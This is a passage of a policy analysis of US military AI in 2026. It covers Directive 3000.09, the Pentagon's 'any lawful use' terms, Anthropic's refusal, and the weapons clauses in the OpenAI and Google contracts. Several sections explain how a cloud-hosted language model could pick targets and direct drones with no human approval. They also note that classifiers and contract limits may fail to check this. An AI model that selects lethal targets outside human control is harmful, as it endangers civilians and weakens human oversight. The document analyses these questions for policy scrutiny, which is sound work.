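Commentators disagree about whether the update should redefine autonomous weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition already covers ordinary weapons that have existed for decades. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that in practice it covers too little, because people still apply it to the drone or missile that delivers the force, even though the software commanding many drones may pick the targets and decide when to strike. CSIS would extend the term to any "agent", including such software, that can select and engage targets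 without further human intervention. An orchestrator built on a language model could then need its own senior review.

The directive arguably covers some of this software already. If a program chooses targets and sends drones to attack them without anyone's approval, the program and the drones together can select and engage targets. The directive doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, because it doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons. CSIS suggests that its definition would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but the definition is narrower than that, since it still excludes systems that need a human to intervene. Tan, who raised the problem of the scattered tank formation, would update the existing definitions without overhauling them.

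### Any lawful use

A policy separate from the directive governs the terms on which the Pentagon buys AI. In a strategy memo dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Hegseth instructed the department to require its suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. The memo gave officials 180 days to put that language into contracts for AI services. It also called for models free of usage-policy limits that might restrict lawful military applications.

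No US statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The law of war restricts how armed forces may use them, and Directive 3000.09 adds a review, but the directive is a policy the Pentagon can change. If the Pentagon relaxes it and puts a company's model into a weapon that chooses its own targets, a company that has accepted any lawful use without further terms cannot object under its contract. Anthropic refused to give up its exception for such weapons, and the Pentagon retaliated.

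The government bases its case on democratic accountability. In the June memorandum, Trump attributes public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process to the people who carry out the mission. On this view, elected leaders and the officers who answer to them should make decisions about force, not company executives, who answer to neither voters nor commanders.

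Officials also worry about depending on a supplier during an operation. The memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows exceptions lasting up to a year. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz describe this as a rule against companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology.

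The remaining argument is that existing rules are enough. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said the armed forces comply with the law and with the department's own rules, which keep a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official attributed this to Directive 3000.09 and said responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

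That statement makes the directive sound stricter than it is. The rules on human judgment don't mention a human in the loop, and they allow weapons that attack without anyone approving the target. The official may have counted the decision to launch as the critical one, but by that standard a human was also in the loop at Zaporizhzhia.

The worry about suppliers is more convincing, at least where soldiers already rely on a system. If a company could switch off a model during a battle because it disliked the mission, people might die. A limit that both sides agree on in advance is less dangerous, since the Pentagon can plan around it or buy from someone else, and the memorandum encourages agencies to use several suppliers. Models that refuse requests are a harder case, because an unexpected refusal during an operation could do as much damage as a deliberate shutdown.

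The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, and the president has ordered it to. This is the most direct reply to the claim that existing rules suffice. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, told NOTUS that taking humans out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war, and asked Hegseth what the department was considering for the update. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, is less worried because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. Commanders have good reason to reject a weapon that misses or attacks their own troops, but less reason to reject one that reliably destroys the right kind of object without detecting the civilians next to it.

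### Plans for autonomous warfare on a larger scale

The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use uncrewed weapons in much greater numbers. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, one of the bodies behind the orchestrator contest, started in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. CSIS puts the group's 2027 budget request at roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces in operations. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the stated aim is to address an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology. Each of the armed services will also set up a component of the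 command.

The Pentagon wants to move quickly on its Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a planning memo of 30 November set deadlines of 4 December for guidance to the forces, the end of December for talks with Congress and 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander. The command should have an initial ability to operate by 1 October 2027. It needs authority from Congress, but the two officials running the project wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

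They describe the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which need not be fully autonomous, since many of the drones could have remote pilots. But CSIS estimates that a single Ukrainian or Russian strike drone takes three to six people to operate, including the pilot, an engineer and a commander. Armed forces that want hundreds of thousands of drones have a strong incentive to let one person supervise many of them, and to let the software choose targets when the radio link fails. If they did, the Pentagon would need many more senior reviews, or more waivers.

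### Attempts to put human control into law

If elected officials should decide how the military uses force, that includes Congress, which could require human control by statute, and the Pentagon could not change that by itself. Existing law mostly requires the Pentagon to report to Congress. The 2024 defence act requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days when it changes the directive, and the 2025 act requires periodic reports on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

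Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a stronger rule in March 2026. According to congress.wiki's summary, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would prohibit autonomous lethal force without strict human oversight unless the secretary of defense personally waived the limit in writing. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reported that Slotkin expected the annual defence bill to include her legislation. An emerging version of that bill would ban the Pentagon from firing autonomous systems to kill without human authorisation.

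In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the bill with different wording. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would forbid the use of AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This is the directive's standard, and the draft doesn't explain what the judgment would consist of, so it is harder to check than authorisation, which somebody either gave or did not.

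Other parts of the draft go further than the directive. According to Liang, it would require that human operators be able to supervise a system, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. If these rules apply to every autonomous weapon, a drone that nobody can contact after launch would have difficulty meeting them. The draft would also make senior review a legal requirement. The only military use of AI in weapons that it bans outright is deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

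The draft provision, which Small Wars Journal credits to an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, would keep a human role, but a person could fill it by supervising a weapon without approving its targets. Small Wars Journal therefore goes too far in predicting that the provision will stop the Pentagon from removing humans from the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. The safeguards would also depend on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to check that the weapons work as expected. The department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

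The House committee's version, also from June, would leave more to the Pentagon. It requires the department to consider many of the same issues when updating its directive, but gives less detail about what the new directive should say. ARI criticised the House draft in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* for failing to strengthen human control. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, predicted to NOTUS that any policy on this technology would be out of date within six months, which would be a reason to be wary of detailed rules. A statute is harder to update than a directive, though a requirement that someone be able to stop an attack would probably stay relevant longer than a rule about particular software.

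The Senate committee passed its draft by 18 votes to 9. Slotkin and Kelly both voted against it despite supporting its AI provisions. Slotkin objected to the $1.15 trillion budget and to the bill's failure to mention the war in Iran, but took credit for the "first-ever guardrails" on the Pentagon's use of AI (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee*, 2026). On 8 December the House and Senate each released a new version of the bill, but they had not yet settled all their differences, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

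## What company leaders and staff said in 2026

Months before Congress took up these bills, the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept any lawful use of its models. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February 2026, a day before the deadline. Within about two months, OpenAI and Google had signed classified agreements with the Pentagon, while saying that they too opposed autonomous weapons. By then, hundreds of their employees had signed letters asking for firm limits. The leaders and the letter-writers used similar phrases to mean different things. Amodei had written that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons, although many people thought he opposed them.

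### Amodei's refusal

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which sets out Anthropic's refusal, begins with the company's work for the armed forces. Officials were already using its model, Claude, for tasks such as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company wanted two exceptions to allowing any lawful use of Claude, for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its contracts had never included either use.

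Amodei conceded that partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine are "vital to the defense of democracy" and that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he said today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, so selling them for this purpose would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that, without proper oversight, nobody can rely on such weapons to show the judgment of trained soldiers, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the technology more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

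Anthropic's offer to help make fully autonomous weapons work suggests that it does not object to them in principle. Amodei confirmed this the next day, hours after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors' dealings with a company. "We are not categorically against fully autonomous weapons," Amodei said in an interview published as CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Anthropic's limit is therefore conditional, and the interview explains the conditions better than the written statement does.

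One condition is reliability. Amodei said AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved technically, and a weapon built on one might shoot a civilian or a friendly soldier. The other condition is oversight. Amodei gave the example of an army of ten million drones coordinated by one person or a few. Human soldiers belong to a chain of accountability that assumes they use common sense, and some of them might refuse an outrageous order. Even if the drones never missed, there would still be the question of "who is holding the button and who can say no". Better models alone would therefore not satisfy Amodei, though he also said the United States might one day need such a fleet because its adversaries will have one.

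Amodei did not say how either condition could be met, and he gave no maximum error rate or list of required safeguards. He called Anthropic "a good judge of what our models can do reliably", which suggests that the company would decide when its models were ready. He would leave oversight to Congress in the long run, with Anthropic keeping its limit until lawmakers act. If Congress passed rules that allowed fully autonomous weapons, a company would have much less reason to set its own limit.

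Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance is different because it rests on principle rather than on the reliability of the models. He calls such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" even where it is legal, and argues that it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Better models would make this worse. Amodei offered no joint research on how to do such surveillance well, and told CBS, "That one we can rule out." His objection is narrow, since he supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

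Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei's objection to the weapons also sounds closer to a principle. Alongside the right not to be spied on, he listed the right of military officers to make decisions about war and "not turn it over completely to a machine". Taken literally, that objection would remain however much the technology improved. But "completely" could still allow an officer to decide only whether to launch, and Amodei's explicit denial later in the conversation that his objection is categorical should count for more than a passing phrase.

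It is also unclear which weapons the limit covers. The written statement describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that remove people from the loop "entirely" and choose and attack targets by themselves. The interview describes them as weapons that fire "without any human involvement". Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor can stop it. Amodei's definition may exclude such weapons, because supervision is a kind of human involvement. It certainly excludes a model that ranks targets for an officer to approve. Anthropic's limit could therefore stop applying if models and oversight improved enough, if Congress legislated, or if somebody supervised the weapon.

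### Before and after the dispute

Amodei had made the same concession, and the same argument for oversight, before the Pentagon issued its ultimatum. In a January essay, he wrote that fully autonomous weapons "have legitimate uses in defending democracy". The newsletter Nonzero quotes the line to rebut what it calls the myth that Amodei opposes these weapons. According to The Decoder, his main worry in the essay was that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

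At the end of June, a court released emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that Amodei held to the same two limits throughout, while the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses". Michael had been harsher in public, calling Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex" during the February talks. He argued more calmly in an interview quoted by CBS News: "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing."

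In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes legislation to address the worry about oversight. He would require autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers instead of following orders blindly. A legal review panel or the courts might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the systems to seek out and obey legitimate authority. Amodei would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, ideally by the police as well as the armed forces, because there is "no justification for their use against Americans". He sees a "legitimate case" for using them against a foreign enemy, such as Russia in its invasion of Ukraine.

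The essay changes Amodei's position in one respect by proposing a categorical ban on domestic use. Amodei fears that a government could use an automated army to entrench its power, and a more reliable army would be better at that. The limit on use in foreign wars remains conditional, but the conditions are now closer to something a legislator could draft. They would still be difficult to build into a weapon. A court order cannot reach a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, which may be why Amodei emphasises the coordinating systems. A machine trained to obey legitimate authority would also need some way to detect forged orders. Amodei recommends these measures to lawmakers but does not promise that Anthropic will refuse to supply a weapon that lacks such safeguards.

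### OpenAI's red line and Altman's wording

On the evening of Amodei's refusal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the company had long believed AI should not be used for "mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons". Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that Altman also hoped for a contract covering every use except those that were unlawful or "unsuited to cloud deployments", such as "autonomous offensive weapons". This exclusion differed from the belief stated in the same memo, because it referred to "offensive" rather than "lethal" weapons and was based on where the software runs.

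OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon the next day. Altman described one of its principles as "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes this alongside the company's other statements. On 28 February OpenAI published its red line against using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The table applies each wording to two weapons.

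| OpenAI's wording | Where it appeared | Ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself | Attack drone that picks its own human target after a commander launches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "autonomous lethal weapons" | Altman's memo, 26 February | Probably allowed, since it attacks missiles | Excluded |
| No "autonomous offensive weapons" | The same memo, on the contract Altman wanted | Allowed | Excluded |
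| "Human responsibility for the use of force" | Altman's description of the agreement | Allowed | Allowed, if the commander is responsible |
| No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" | OpenAI's announcement, 28 February | Excluded | Excluded, if OpenAI's model directs the drone |

OpenAI's red line restricts what the software may do, while Altman's principle concerns who is responsible for the result. A commander can be held responsible for a drone strike even if nobody saw the target beforehand. Armed forces already hold commanders responsible for the weapons they use, so the principle requires little change from the Pentagon. Altman also says human responsibility applies to autonomous weapon systems, which suggests that the principle does not ban them.

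Altman's version is probably closer to what the two sides agreed. The contract clause OpenAI published restricts the use of its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. But OpenAI has kept repeating the stricter version. On 12 May, it replied to a letter from Amnesty International about human rights and military AI, listing the red lines and writing that they "are included in our agreement" with the department. Amnesty had sent similar questions to Anthropic, which had not replied by the time Amnesty International's *Global* published OpenAI's answer.

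OpenAI answered "No" to the question of whether the agreement would let the Pentagon power autonomous weapons with its models, and said it was "confident that this cannot happen". It cited existing law and policy, which is weak support because neither bans such weapons. It also said that its models run only in the cloud and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Cloud-only use does rule out a model on board, but a model in the cloud could still direct drones by radio. OpenAI also relies on its own staff and on classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Transformer relays an objection from a source quoted by The Verge, who said that a classifier could not confirm whether a human had reviewed the model's decision to attack.

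Altman was blunter at a private staff meeting on 3 March, where he said that OpenAI does not control how the Pentagon uses its technology in operations and that those decisions are the military's responsibility, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026). This need not contradict the red line, because a company can agree on limits in advance without approving each mission. Amodei also disclaimed any say over particular operations. But the less OpenAI can influence an operation, the more the red line depends on the contract and on technical barriers that its engineers cannot always monitor.

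OpenAI and Anthropic were also less opposed to each other than the sequence of events suggests. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI lab the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

### Google, xAI and the other companies

When Google reached its own classified agreement in late April, it said it remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against using AI for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Axios reports that Google and OpenAI both say they have the same red lines, but Google's statement contains a condition that OpenAI's red line lacks. Google's wording would allow a weapon that picks its own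 targets if the oversight were appropriate. Google doesn't define "appropriate", much as the Pentagon's directive leaves human judgment undefined. The condition could also be read as applying to surveillance, so it is unclear what the consensus would stop the Pentagon from doing.

After Google deleted its ban on weapons work in February 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the company's values had not changed and that "the benefits have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm", according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). This test could permit or rule out a fully autonomous weapon, depending on who weighs the benefits and risks. Alex Turner, then a DeepMind research scientist, objected that Google could not weigh the harms of uses that a classified customer would never report to it.

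xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before Amodei's refusal. Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's company had agreed to "all lawful purposes", the standard that Anthropic rejected. Musk signed the 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but under those terms xAI would have no contractual ground for objecting if the Pentagon lawfully used its model, Grok, in one. The pledge now depends on the customer's choices.

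Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The brief takes a position on how the government may treat a supplier, not necessarily on autonomous weapons, since a company can defend a competitor's right to refuse work that it would accept itself. Leaders' statements matter less at Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers than at Anthropic or OpenAI, because a new promise cannot control how people use models they have already downloaded.

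### The case against refusing

Companies that work mainly for armed forces think it is a mistake to refuse this work. Palmer Luckey, a founder of the drone maker Anduril, argued in a 2025 television interview that the choice is between smart weapons and dumb ones, and that there is nothing morally superior about a land mine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank. Alex Karp, the head of the data-analysis company Palantir, argued in a book published the same year that Silicon Valley's engineers have a duty to help defend the country that made their success possible. They argue that if engineers decline, the armed forces will still fight, but with worse tools, and governments with fewer scruples will not wait. Amodei accepts much of this, which is why he supports partially autonomous weapons and will not rule out fully autonomous ones. Luckey's comparison is convincing against land mines,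 which attack whatever sets them off, but less so against a drone whose pilot picks the target before the software takes over. Anthropic was willing to support weapons of that kind.

### Letters from staff

Employees began organising before the deadline passed. An open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to stand together and keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google early on, and the total soon reached the hundreds, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The signatories thought the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that a rival would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees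 sign open letter urging limits*. OpenAI announced its agreement a day or so later.

The letter opposed letting the Pentagon use the companies' models for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", so a weapon with a human supervisor might have satisfied it. This was a weaker demand than the 2018 pledge, which rejected any weapon that kills without a human making the final decision. The employees may have simply wanted to back the position Anthropic was already defending, but they also adopted its vagueness about what a human has to do.

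More than 100 Google employees who work on AI made a similar request to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had already voiced support for Anthropic. They wanted Google to prevent its model, Gemini, from being used to surveil Americans or in autonomous weapons without human oversight. Turner, who organised a petition to Dean at the time, later said it had about 250 signatures.

Workers at Google, Microsoft and Amazon made broader demands in another letter. They called on executives to "reject the Pentagon's advances" and disclose contracts with immigration and border agencies, and asked for a federal law restricting AI in violence and mass surveillance, according to HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. In the text published by the Kashmir Reader, they warned of drones "that kill people without the approval of any human". Requiring human approval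 is stricter than requiring oversight, because approval has to come before the attack. The workers also cited xAI's agreement to deploy Grok on classified systems, "as far as we know, without any guardrails", as a sign of what their own employers might accept. Technology founders, engineers and investors sent the Pentagon and Congress a separate letter, which focused on the government's treatment of Anthropic.

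Google staff had earlier asked for better wording, but on 27 April employees sent Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, a letter urging him to refuse all classified military work. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) reported more than 560 signatures, and Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reported more than 600. The signatories included at least 20 directors and vice presidents, as well as senior DeepMind researchers. They named lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as harmful uses, but wrote that their concern "extends beyond" these.

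The Google employees argued that the company would be unable to monitor what anyone did with its models on classified military networks, because these are often air-gapped, meaning physically cut off from the internet. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* summarises the letter as saying that this would leave "trust us" as the only safeguard. If the employees were right, even a categorical ban in the contract would be hard to enforce, and the wording Amodei and Altman had focused on would matter less than whether anyone could check compliance. However, refusing all classified work would also exclude harmless projects and leave the Pentagon to suppliers that ask for no limits.

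Google signed anyway, and reports of the agreement appeared while the letter was circulating. Eight years earlier, a staff protest had ended the company's part in Project Maven. Fortune (2026) described the new agreement as a test of whether employees have any real power over how others use the technology they create. Only hundreds signed the letter, compared with thousands in 2018. The earlier protest still had some effect. Press reports in March said that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to depend on Google because it might back out again. Spill reports that hundreds of workers in Google's British AI division have since voted to unionise over military uses of their work.

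### Resignations

Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior employee responsible for hardware and operations in OpenAI's robotics division, resigned in early March, within about a week of the company announcing its deal. She said OpenAI had not defined its guardrails well enough before the announcement. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her as accepting that AI has "an important role in national security". She objected to surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and to "lethal autonomy without human authorization", which she thought deserved more deliberation. Authorisation is a clearer standard than the "responsibility" that Altman had described. OpenAI's reply, which The Decoder added to its story *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), mostly corrected her job title, saying that she had not led all of robotics and was not a researcher.

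Turner left Google DeepMind over its agreement. He had drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules, including a body to review military contracts, and sent them to Hassabis, who referred him to policy staff. By Turner's account, nobody there evaluated the proposal before Google signed. He publicly criticised the agreement as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" and said that Google "can't veto usage". In Transformer, he disputes Hassabis's claim in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Hassabis himself had announced the removal of the bans on weapons and surveillance. Both of Hassabis's statements are public, but Turner's account of the internal discussions is one-sided, and others may have resisted the deal in ways he did not see.

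Turner thought that colleagues who had signed the 2018 pledge, including Hassabis and Dean, should explain how they could stay, admit that they no longer held to it, or leave. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March, stayed when Google signed its agreement in April, and had left the company by early August, though nothing public links his departure to the Pentagon.

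## What the military contracts say

Turner complained that Google's agreement contained no legal restrictions. Outsiders can rarely check a claim like that, because neither the Pentagon nor the companies have published a full contract. OpenAI has released a few paragraphs of its contract, and journalists have reported a couple of sentences from Google's. Court papers describe the terms Anthropic worked under, and a freedom-of-information lawsuit has produced several hundred pages, many of them heavily redacted. These fragments show that the companies accepted quite different limits, and that the limit in OpenAI's contract is much weaker than the company's public red line.

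### The prototype agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The office said the purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out tasks in several steps, for a variety of missions (CDAO, 2025). In the announcement, the office did not mention any limits on use.

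Reporters sued for the contracts with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages, which The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, join its crisis simulations and forecast the risks of future models. In return they could receive briefings on military missions and data for testing their models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products.

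Each contract mentions refining models for areas "such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, thinks this casts doubt on the red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI later defended, since they had already signed contracts to build autonomous systems. The phrase is weaker evidence than she suggests, because an autonomous system might be a supply truck or a program that repairs servers, and the passage lists fields of work but does not specify a weapon. The phrase does show that the Pentagon wanted help with autonomy seven months before OpenAI announced its red lines.

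### OpenAI's weapons clause

The Pentagon later amended these agreements to bring the models onto its classified networks. OpenAI signed its amendment on 27 February 2026 and published the three-sentence passage on weapons the next day. One sentence permits the Pentagon to use the system, another restricts that permission, and the last concerns testing.

| Words in the clause | What they cover | What they leave open |
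|---|---|---|
| "all lawful purposes" | Every use the law allows | Whether the law at signing or at the time of use counts |
| "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols" | Conditions that a use must fit | The Pentagon sets its own requirements and would probably write the protocols |
| "independently direct" | A model that commands a weapon without a person's approval | A model that recommends targets, or whose plan an officer approves |
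| "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Weapons for which some rule demands human control | All other autonomous weapons |
| "other high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" | Decisions that the same rules reserve for a person | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |
| "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" | Testing before deployment, which the directive already demands | The error rate that counts as a pass |

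The clause's effect depends mostly on its words about human control. Suppose an OpenAI model on a Pentagon server commands twenty armed drones. An officer orders it to destroy enemy vehicles in a valley, and the model picks each vehicle and sends a drone to hit it without human approval. The model is independently directing autonomous weapons, so the restriction applies if some law, regulation or policy requires human control. No US statute does. The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets, but states disagree about whether a person must verify each one. Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate levels of human judgment, and the Pentagon could argue that the officer exercised it when giving the order. If that argument is right, nothing requires human control here, and the permission for all lawful purposes covers the attack.

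On a more generous reading, the directive amounts to a requirement of human control, because it sets a standard of human judgment and requires that operators be able to switch a weapon's functions on and off. The clause would then bar OpenAI's models from any weapon that broke the directive. That would have some value, because a breach of the Pentagon's internal policy would also be a breach of contract, for which OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement. But OpenAI would have gained no limits beyond those the Pentagon had already set for itself.

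Several lawyers have reached a similar conclusion. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who says the only real restriction beyond obeying the law is that the department must follow its own policy, which it can change at any time. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called everything after the permission "window dressing". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, agreed with Gao's interpretation.

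### Whether the contract fixes today's policy

The Pentagon is overdue to update the directive, so it matters whether the clause refers to the policy in force in February 2026 or to any later version. OpenAI claims that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon must follow those standards even if it changes its rules. When someone on X asked which date counted for "applicable law", Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied that the company had intended the date of signing.

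Howard and Versweyveld argue that OpenAI's published contract text doesn't protect against later changes in the law. They cite *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), in which a railroad had promised an injured couple free travel for life. Congress later banned free passes, and the Supreme Court ruled that the couple could no longer enforce the promise. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed to comply with all applicable statutes, and Howard and Versweyveld read the judgment as holding that this included future statutes. Parties who want to preserve the law of a particular date can write a "freezing clause", which is common in international investment agreements. OpenAI's published text has no such clause, and a court might not enforce one against the US government. Howard and Versweyveld also argue that the sentence about Directive 3000.09 only describes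 the directive and doesn't make it a term of the contract.

The court cases are less decisive than this suggests. In *Mottley*, Congress had made the law stricter, and an old contract could not preserve a freedom that the new law removed. OpenAI faces the opposite problem, that the Pentagon might loosen its policy. *Mottley* does not stop a customer from promising to meet a higher standard than the law requires. The government may also owe damages when it changes the law to a contractor's disadvantage, according to Howard and Versweyveld's own account of *Winstar*.

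But they are probably right about the wording. The restriction on autonomous weapons applies where policy "requires" human control. It doesn't date that policy, so the natural reading is the policy in force when the Pentagon uses the model. The only date in the passage is the directive's, which appears in the sentence about testing. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator thezvi sees a case that this sentence fixes the 2023 version, but adds that the directive is little barrier in practice. Even if OpenAI won that argument, the 2023 directive allows weapons to choose their own targets once they have passed the required tests and reviews.

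OpenAI amended the agreement on 2 March, the day Howard and Versweyveld published their analysis. The new language prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including through personal data the government buys. The amendment OpenAI announced did not change the weapons clause. Months later, OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines.

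The amendment shows that the Pentagon could accept a limit stricter than the law. Carson, whose comments thezvi reproduces, thought the rule on purchased data went beyond current law if the Pentagon applied it in good faith, though he also described how a determined government lawyer might get around it. The Pentagon might have refused a similar sentence requiring a person to approve every target, but it could hardly have argued that such limits are impossible in principle.

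### Servers, classifiers and cleared staff

In addition to the clause, OpenAI runs the models only on remote servers, keeps control of its own safety software, including the classifiers, and has security-cleared engineers and researchers "in the loop". OpenAI says these arrangements let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

OpenAI's staff do not seem to have a role in approving attacks. According to The Intercept, the amendment of 27 February provides for company engineers to help government employees install and use the system, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. An engineer there might notice misuse, but nothing in the disclosed text gives OpenAI's staff a say over a strike. A section called "System Oversight" might give them a larger role, but the government redacted all of it.

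The classifiers also raise a legal problem. According to Transformer, The Verge's source, who doubted that classifiers could detect human review, also said OpenAI could not use them to block an action the government had determined was legal. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety software. Both claims could be true if OpenAI may design the software as it likes but may not use it to deny the Pentagon a lawful use. The published text doesn't settle the matter.

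OpenAI's most definite claim is that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because that "would require edge deployment", meaning that the models would run on the device rather than on remote servers. There is some truth in this. CSIS notes that most uncrewed vehicles fall or drift off course when jamming cuts their link, so a weapon that has to keep choosing targets through jamming needs its software on board.

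But the same dependence on a link weakens OpenAI's argument. Most drones today rely on a connection to a human who flies them, identifies targets and decides when to fire, and a model on a server could do these jobs over the same connection. In the example of the valley, the drones would send video to the server. The model would pick out a vehicle and send its position to the nearest drone, and a small vision program on board would steer the drone over the last stretch even if the link failed. No person would have chosen the target, even though OpenAI's model never left the server. Under Directive 3000.09's definition, the model and drones together would be a fully autonomous weapon.

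Parts of this arrangement already exist. Transformer reports that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often carry a cheap computer for split-second recognition and leave other work to the cloud. The Atlantic reported, in a passage quoted by the link blog skybrian, that Anthropic had considered a similar promise to keep its model out of the weapons themselves and found it inadequate. Armed forces can now coordinate drones through mesh networks, in which machines relay data to one another and which can include cloud data centres. Anthropic saw the boundary between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient". The military also has an incentive to keep drones connected for as long as possible, because the most capable models run in the cloud.

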